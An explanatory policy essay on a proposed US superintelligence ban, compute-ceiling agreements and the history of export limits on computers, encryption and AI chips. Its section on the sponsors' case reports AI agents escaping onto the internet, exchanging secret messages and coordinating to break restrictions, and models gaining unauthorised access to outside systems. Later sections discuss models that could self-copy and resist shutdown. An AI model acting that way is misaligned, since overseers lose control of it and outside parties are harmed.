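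The part about disempowering humanity does not require the counting, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer this from smaller tasks, with the same uncertainty that companies already face when they test for weapons skills.

### The six precursor characteristics

The permanent ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill prohibits any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six of them. Combining Reason's account with those in HK01 and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives six traits, presumably the full list:

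1. automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
2. carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks;
3. helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
4. deceiving humans;
5. modifying its own functions;
6. evading commands to shut down.

These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence, and several resemble the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. But under those frameworks, companies generally assess whether a model gives *significant* help with a weapon and what safeguards are in place. Under the bill, having one of these traits is enough for a ban, and safeguards seem to make no difference unless they remove the trait.

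Some of the traits are very broad. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves notes for later use is arguably modifying its functions, and a model that bluffs at poker is deceiving humans. A court would probably read the list more narrowly, but the sponsors would do better to write the narrower meaning into the text so that developers don't have to guess it.

### Forbidden acts, the pause and the department

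The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system. Deployment includes internal use, so the bill covers models that a developer keeps for its own staff, which the state laws treat much more lightly. Tom's Guide also lists acquiring and distributing as prohibited acts. The ban on possession could cause trouble for users of open models, since anyone who had downloaded one with strong hacking skills, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, might be holding a banned system.

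The temporary ceiling applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy any not yet released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but only unchanged. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards, its developer could put a filter in front of the model but could not retrain it to resist the attack.

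The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. This leaves the length of the pause largely to the president, who appoints the department's head. The president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by rushing through a few undemanding rules and declaring the department ready. Government departments rarely fill every post, so the pause could also drag on without the president intending it.

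After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. They would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built despite the law.

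The penalties are far heavier than the fines in the state laws. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a company that broke the law would face forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be barred from working in the AI industry for ten years.

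Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers often can't predict which abilities a large training run will produce, so an executive who approved a run would know that a banned trait might appear. A prosecutor could call the approval reckless even if the company had hoped to avoid the trait and tested for it afterwards.

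### Whether the text already bans current models

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, and it bases this on the sponsors' own press release, which states that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both as forbidden traits.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The share had been 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). METR's November assessment also makes it hard to deny that Anthropic's models accelerate research.

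The sponsors could reply that the clause refers to automating "the process" of AI research. A court could take this to mean the whole process, which no company has automated. But the clause also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A judge might call the upper figure great and the lower one modest, and a developer would have to decide whether the clause covered its system before anyone had settled the matter.

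Covering current models may also be partly intentional. In the press release, Casar says the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Yet he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Smaller models could continue, but the department is supposed to license advanced models after the pause, and it would have none to approve if all of them display a forbidden trait.

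Developers could try to remove the traits under the department's supervision, but when Moonshot tried to make its model worse at hacking, it removed only part of the skill. An AI's ability to do AI research also comes largely from its skill at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already losing control of their models. According to the 3 September release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI models being tested also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and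 that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

These incidents are good evidence that companies contain their models badly. They support tighter rules on testing and internet access more directly than they support a permanent ban, because better containment might have prevented all of them. The sponsors would presumably answer that containment only has to fail once with a system that can outthink the people guarding it.

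They also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised in some form to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and have kept racing. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote its policy in 2026, which supports their point. Casar told Roll Call that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and endorsed the bill.

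The case for urgency depends on how quickly superintelligence could arrive. Cotra wrote in November that if the current acceleration in research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Congress could easily take longer than that to set up a new department, so a sponsor who took the extrapolation seriously would want the pause to start before the department exists. But InfoCom lists reasons why the acceleration might not compound, including limited hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating the last parts of research.

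### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He said on a podcast in November that such a bill would be an important priority and might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

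The term is hard to define because people use it for very different things. CityNews reports that some companies apply it whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does all of that work autonomously. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation without human intervention.

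A ban based on the broad meaning would cover ordinary practice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A programmer who accepted a suggestion from an AI assistant while working on a training script could be breaking the law. A ban based on the narrow meaning would cover too little. A company could have AI agents design, run and interpret every experiment and still avoid the ban, because an employee clicking "approve" once a day would count as human intervention.

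Lawmakers could instead choose a point in between, such as a maximum share of research that AI may lead. Anthropic's 26% shows that a company can produce such a figure, but two companies might not calculate it the same way. A developer near the limit could also lower its reported share by breaking large tasks into small ones and having people assign each of them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that automated research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, and that most of it will happen out of public view. A law that takes effect only at a clear moment of self-improvement may therefore never apply.

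InfoCom reports on a different proposal, from a group that includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research is automated and how fast capabilities are improving. Governments could then limit the rate of improvement and stop high-stakes experiments. Limiting the rate avoids arguments over what counts as self-improvement, but it requires measuring progress, which still seems difficult given METR's wide range for one company.

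### Definitions and numbers

The bill's two ceilings have opposite weaknesses. The numerical ceiling is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. It would prohibit training a new model on the scale of the original GPT-4 but allow one like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is more capable.

A ban that defines superintelligence by its capabilities applies however a developer achieves them, so it doesn't go out of date as methods improve. But developers can't be sure they are complying with it. Cautious companies would stop far below the line, while reckless ones would carry on and argue later about whether they had crossed it, which is roughly the reverse of what the ban's sponsors want. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

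It makes some sense to use the number for the temporary ceiling and the definition for the permanent one, because a number has less time to go out of date during a short pause. The definition would work better if the department had to decide in advance whether it covered each model. Developers would then know whether their models were covered, and prosecutors could concentrate on companies that ignored a decision.

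### An international ceiling on training

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement based on a limit on training compute, designed to keep that limit from going out of date. As Barnett (2026) describes it in *The Closing Window*, countries would prohibit any training run above a fixed amount of compute. Below that ceiling, developers could still do smaller runs or train models for narrow, safe purposes, but on monitored chips, so that inspectors could check that only approved work was running. People could keep using existing models.

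To make this enforceable, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Small clusters could stay outside the system, so the agreement has to keep them too small to matter. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ operations and an unmonitored cluster may contain 100 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At their full rated speed, they perform

100 × 1.9 × 10²⁰ = 1.9 × 10²² operations a week

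and would take about a year to reach the ceiling. Real chips run slower than this, though newer models are faster. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the same cluster could match a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over five weeks.

The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make the ceiling less effective, mainly work that increases general AI capabilities. Barnett thinks some such restriction is necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Officials could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is a drastic step for a field that publishes most of its ideas openly, and researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Enforcement is easier because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret project would struggle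 to hide their absence. That advantage disappears once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Countries would have to inspect one another, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop for long without knowing that the other has stopped too. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties suggest that such inspections are politically possible, but limits on AI would probably be harder to verify, because a missile is a large object with one purpose, while a data centre can switch from serving a chatbot to training a forbidden model on the same day.

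### What hardware monitoring can verify

Inspectors could already find most of the relevant hardware. A few large data centres hold the great majority of AI computing power, and only a small number of factories make the most advanced chips. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records can help show whether a country has an undeclared site. The remaining chips are harder to find, especially those that smugglers have sold without records or that armies keep in secret facilities. A small percentage of the world's chips could still be enough for a large training run.

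Inspectors can't yet reliably tell what the chips are doing. The agreement needs monitoring that can distinguish training from inference without exposing companies' secrets. Barnett says such methods have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and must be able to withstand attacks by a state. They also have to work without the cooperation of the data centre's owner, who may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

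Verifying where chips are located is another open problem. Future chips could have a built-in mechanism that confirms their location and disables them if it cannot. Governments would need to require this mechanism before manufacturers sold the chips, and it would not help locate chips already in use.

If nobody trusted the monitoring, countries could fall back on cruder methods. They could show inspectors everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Switching them off is probably the most convincing method, but it would also stop people from using existing models and so lose most of the benefits that the agreement is meant to protect.

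### How governments could lose the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, identifies fifteen pathways that could make such an agreement impossible even if governments later wanted one. The paper sorts them into four groups and judges how far governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
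| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Methods for deceiving chip monitors |
| Training thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI and greater use of inference compute | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

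The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A government can replace a weak enforcement policy, but it can't make people forget a more efficient training method. Distributed training, which spreads one run across many separate sites, could make it harder to rely on inspecting large data centres.

The pathways also reinforce one another. If governments lose track of chips, for example, every gain in efficiency becomes more dangerous because more people outside the monitored centres can use it. Political resistance to the limits could also grow as workers, hospitals and armies come to depend on AI.

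The classification rests on Barnett's judgement and gives no probabilities, and some entries are debatable. A government might find it easier to recover hidden chips than to break the influence of an industry that much of the economy relies on, yet the table rates the industry's influence as more reversible. Barnett's central argument doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so governments may not realise they have passed a point of no return until afterwards.

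Control becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a cluster of only a few. Monitors who previously had to watch only large data centres would then have to watch small ones too, possibly a very large number of them.

Deleting the model would not solve this. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the model over thousands of chips and repeatedly save its state. Even if a company destroyed every copy, it could not prove it to a suspicious foreign government. The American bill's plan to have officials supervise the destruction of a superintelligence requires a way to verify deletion, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

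Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to recall, since thousands of people may download them within days. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown might be impossible to recall. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as countermeasures, and warns that even these might fail.

The agreement lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. This assumption is weak because Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, to include any model that can substantially help develop a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to do so. Given the evidence that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic, some current models may well meet this definition. If they do, governments would have to monitor inference from the start, and the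 agreement would be much more expensive than it looks.

Barnett's immediate recommendations are more modest. They include locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring methods and requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents. None of these measures would limit capability, and most would be useful even to a government that never imposed a ceiling.

### Limiting the share of compute used for research

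A ceiling on individual training runs doesn't limit how many experiments a company can do below it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development as a whole by moving computing power away from research that makes AI more capable and toward serving customers or safety work.

Each company would log all its computing work, recording who ran it, on which chips and for what purpose. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which work improved capabilities. In one illustrative breakdown, capability research takes 64% of the company's computing capacity, serving customers 19%, safety filters 4%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% serves customers whose exchanges the company later uses for training. The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two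 weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

The proposal avoids much of the difficulty of defining recursive self-improvement. Dean and Larsen count the computing power that AI agents use to do research as part of capability research, along with experiments and training runs, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a human was still in charge.

The obvious weakness is classification. Dean and Larsen concede that capability work is hard to define precisely. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This would keep companies from excusing capability work as safety research, but it would penalise some useful safety research. Companies could also move work to computers that the accounts don't cover, or mislabel it without quite lying.

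To make mislabelling riskier, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute were really capability research, the chance of catching at least one such project would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

or about 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45%, though it would rise to 70% over two independent reports. These figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

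A limit on the share of compute that companies spend on capability research would also weaken as they grew. Suppose a rule cut a company's share from 64% to 20%, and its total compute doubled every year. The company would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 20 months. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount.

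Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. The proposal would therefore start as a reporting duty and become a ceiling only if a law or an agreement set the maximum share.

### Objections to a ceiling

The most common objection to a pause is that rival states would keep developing AI. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, and that the United States is well ahead of China. A pause that starts immediately would bind American companies before any other country had agreed to stop. A year's pause could easily erase their lead, since the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind.

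The sponsors reply that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Supporters can also argue that a country gains nothing by being the first to build a machine that nobody can control. That argument is strong if the danger is as great as they believe, but a government that doubts the danger will see only that it would lose its lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a verified agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

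Critics also point to the lost benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Barnett answers that under a well-designed ceiling, people could keep using existing models and developers could keep training narrow ones. Narrow models might provide much of the medical benefit. But a ceiling would delay some treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Supporters have to argue that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe outweighs those deaths, and they can't reliably quantify that risk. The objection is harder to answer for the precursor ban, which would prohibit useful skills along with dangerous ones and might remove models that people already rely on.

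Finally, a ceiling could *concentrate power*. It would keep the current leaders ahead, since no newcomer could overtake them by building something better. Some of the measures needed to enforce it would also concentrate power. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead, which would make them dependent on a few companies. The American bill would let one department disable systems and withhold charters. After the June order against Anthropic, it isn't far-fetched to worry that a president would use this power against a company he disliked.

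The Hinton group replies, according to InfoCom, that unrestrained acceleration also concentrates power. A small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or country and weaken the institutions meant to hold it in check. Even the prospect of such an advantage could lead to conflict between states. Concentration through acceleration seems the larger danger if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because courts and elections can still restrain a department that abuses its powers. If progress stays gradual, the department would be the bigger worry, because competitors can catch up with a leader.

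## Earlier limits on computers, encryption and AI chips

The United States set numerical limits on computing long before anyone proposed a ceiling on AI training. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers and strong encryption, and since October 2022 it has restricted exports of AI chips. All three limits have required a licence to ship products above a certain performance or key length to certain countries, and officials have usually refused licences for the least trusted countries. None has restricted what Americans could build or buy at home.

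### Supercomputers

In the 1990s, officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This measures speed, while the thresholds in AI laws measure total operations. Officials wanted to keep countries such as Russia and China from using American machines to design weapons or manage a battlefield.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive licensing thresholds below. The figures from 1996 onward are for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

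| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, as officials followed the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the president chose 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to be selling an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 by early 2001. The increase to 190,000 reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

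Some buyers evaded the rule. From 1996, civilian customers in Russia and China could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and the exporter had to certify that the sale qualified. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory then illegally obtained 17 IBM computers according to GAO (1998), or 16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations.

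A legal workaround weakened the limit more. The rule limited only the speed of each machine, so anyone could link ordinary computers into a *cluster* that worked on one problem together. By 1999, people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set the following year. GAO concluded that the whole system was "ineffective". An Indian facility on the US government's list of suspect buyers was advertising a cluster design. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build, since without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A country that couldn't buy a supercomputer could still get the speed from a cluster, but it needed more skilled people to use it.

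The unit had also become outdated. An MTOPS rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data moved between memory, processors and machines. Two computers with the same rating could differ twofold in real performance.

To prevent careless increases, a 1997 law required the president to report to Congress before raising the threshold. The report had to cover all the military uses of computers between the old level and the new one, and their implications for national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase had just opened to civilian buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to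 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report did not fully meet the legal requirements either. Officials knew which computers were on sale, but they apparently never determined which ones would be dangerous for which buyers to have.

The same law made the limit hard to remove. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the law required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

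### The new unit of 2006

In 2006 the US government changed the unit it used to measure computer performance instead of raising the limit again. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced "adjusted peak performance" in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The United States had agreed on the new unit with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls.

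The new formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter most for scientific simulation. It multiplies a computer's speed, in trillions of these operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised design common in supercomputers, and by 0.3 for anything else. The limit was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. The bureau thus stopped trying to control commodity machines and concentrated on expensive ones that few companies could make. It cited Chinese clusters, which already ranked among the world's fastest computers, as a reason for choosing that limit.

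The review also found that a section on licence processing still mentioned a level of 500 MTOPS, which officials had overlooked each time they raised the main limit. Another threshold, for countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism, was 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s.

The new unit lasted longer, but the threshold still had to rise. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) mention two of the increases, and by 2022 it was 29.

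It is hard to say whether the computer limits slowed anyone down. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute some of the backwardness of Soviet technology to the Cold War controls, which the US ran jointly with its allies, but the Soviet economy had many other problems. There is little evidence either way for the 1990s. To simulate a nuclear explosion, a country also needed secret data from real nuclear tests. The need for that data probably protected the US more than the computer limits did, because a roomful of ordinary computers could exceed them.

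### Encryption keys

An encryption key is a secret number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an attacker would have to try. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

For most of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Keys that short could stop a casual snoop, but American intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages.

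Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days using idle workstations. Linked computers thus undermined this limit, as they did the MTOPS rule.

The government raised the limit on key length before abandoning it. From January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a spare copy of a user's key. The usual 56-bit method was DES, a US government standard from 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak DES had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, it needed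 about nine days to try every 56-bit key, so the group was somewhat lucky. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

Two months later the administration announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. This helped companies sell those products, but it was a small concession because their weakness was already public.

Meanwhile, the government was defending the rules in court. Its position was awkward because it had allowed the export of a printed book containing encryption code but refused permission for a disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In April 2000, another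 appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

By then the government had changed the rules. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries, after a one-time technical review. People could also publish source code online if they notified the government.

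The court cases probably helped persuade the US to loosen its limits on exporting encryption, but no final ruling had forced it to. Commercial pressure seems to have mattered more, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption everywhere and foreign companies were already selling it. The limits did slow the spread of strong encryption for a time, because many people outside the US used whatever encryption came with their browser. How much intelligence the US gained as a result is secret.

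The restriction on encryption was still weakening security fifteen years after it ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed support for them. American users were vulnerable too.

### AI chips and the 2022 rule

In October 2022 the US restricted chips that could train advanced AI models, with the stated aim of preventing China from using such models and supercomputers to modernise its military and improve its surveillance. The unit from 2006 was little use for identifying these chips, because it doesn't count operations on the shorter numbers that AI training mostly uses. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only about 9.7 trillion on 64-bit numbers in its ordinary mode. Multiplying the 64-bit figure by the weight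 of 0.3 gives a score of 2.9, a tenth of the threshold for computers at the time.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The result is now called *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The multiplication prevents a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different kind of operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both come to 4,800, which was the limit. For the A100,

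TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

or 4% over.

The restriction applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This second test made sense because thousands of chips have to share results constantly when they train a large model. It could be seen as an attempt to deal with clusters, the problem the MTOPS rule had never solved.

Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, which officials would normally refuse. The rule also covered chips made abroad with certain American technology or software. Without this provision, the rule would have achieved little, since Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan.

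### Chips designed to fit

Nvidia began selling the A800 in China within weeks. It was an A100 with the connection speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It could do just as much arithmetic, but it no longer met the second test for requiring a licence. Nvidia later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

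The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges that chips the first rule did not cover could be nearly as good for training. The revision dropped the connection test and restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a limit on *performance density*, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is restricted if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

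If Nvidia cut an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density as the original, about 6.0, so the rule would cover all three. If Nvidia cut it into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and the rule would not cover them. But a buyer would then need four times as many chips and more equipment to connect them, so the loophole is smaller, though it still exists.

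A second tier covered weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 or, for denser chips, 1,600. Companies could sell these to China without a full licence if they notified the bureau 25 days in advance and it didn't object. The 2023 rule thus combined a near-ban on stronger chips with something closer to a reporting duty for weaker ones. It also required licences for exports to many other countries, to make it harder to send chips to China through them.

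Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under both tiers. The table uses the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

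The H20 was only 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Because connection speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give it faster connections than the A100. The formula also didn't measure memory speed, and the H20's was about twice that of the best A100. The H20 was poor at training but good at answering users' questions, because a chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. This strength became more important as reasoning models spread.

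### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and this time the requirement also covered memory and connection speed. The administration relented in July. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in return for export approvals.

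In December, six senators from both parties tried to stop further concessions with the SAFE Chips Act. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), the bill would have required officials, for at least 30 months, to deny licences for chips more powerful than those already permitted. A few days later, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than three times the TPP of an A100, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

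A January 2026 rule put this into effect. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory speed was also below a limit. The TPP limit below which China could hope to get a chip had risen more than fourfold in just over three years. The MTOPS limits rose faster, but officials usually justified those increases by what was on sale elsewhere. That argument was much weaker in 2026, because China couldn't make nearly enough chips of the H200's quality. A government that sees the chips as a source of revenue also has less reason to keep the limit low.

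### Estimates of smuggling

The official thresholds matter less if restricted chips reach China anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year.

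Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by the number of H100s with the same computing power. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end is not based only on guesses about undetected cases. The more recent of the two studies suggests a considerably bigger problem, though they cover different periods and use different units.

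Trade records support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but a sixfold difference is rare.

The median estimate is large enough to matter for training. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 660,000 of them were in one place and ran at a third of that speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in less than six days. But the chips have many owners, so no single developer could use them all.

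At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded the committee that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied there was evidence of smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, among customers of Nvidia's customers' customers, and that the company had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

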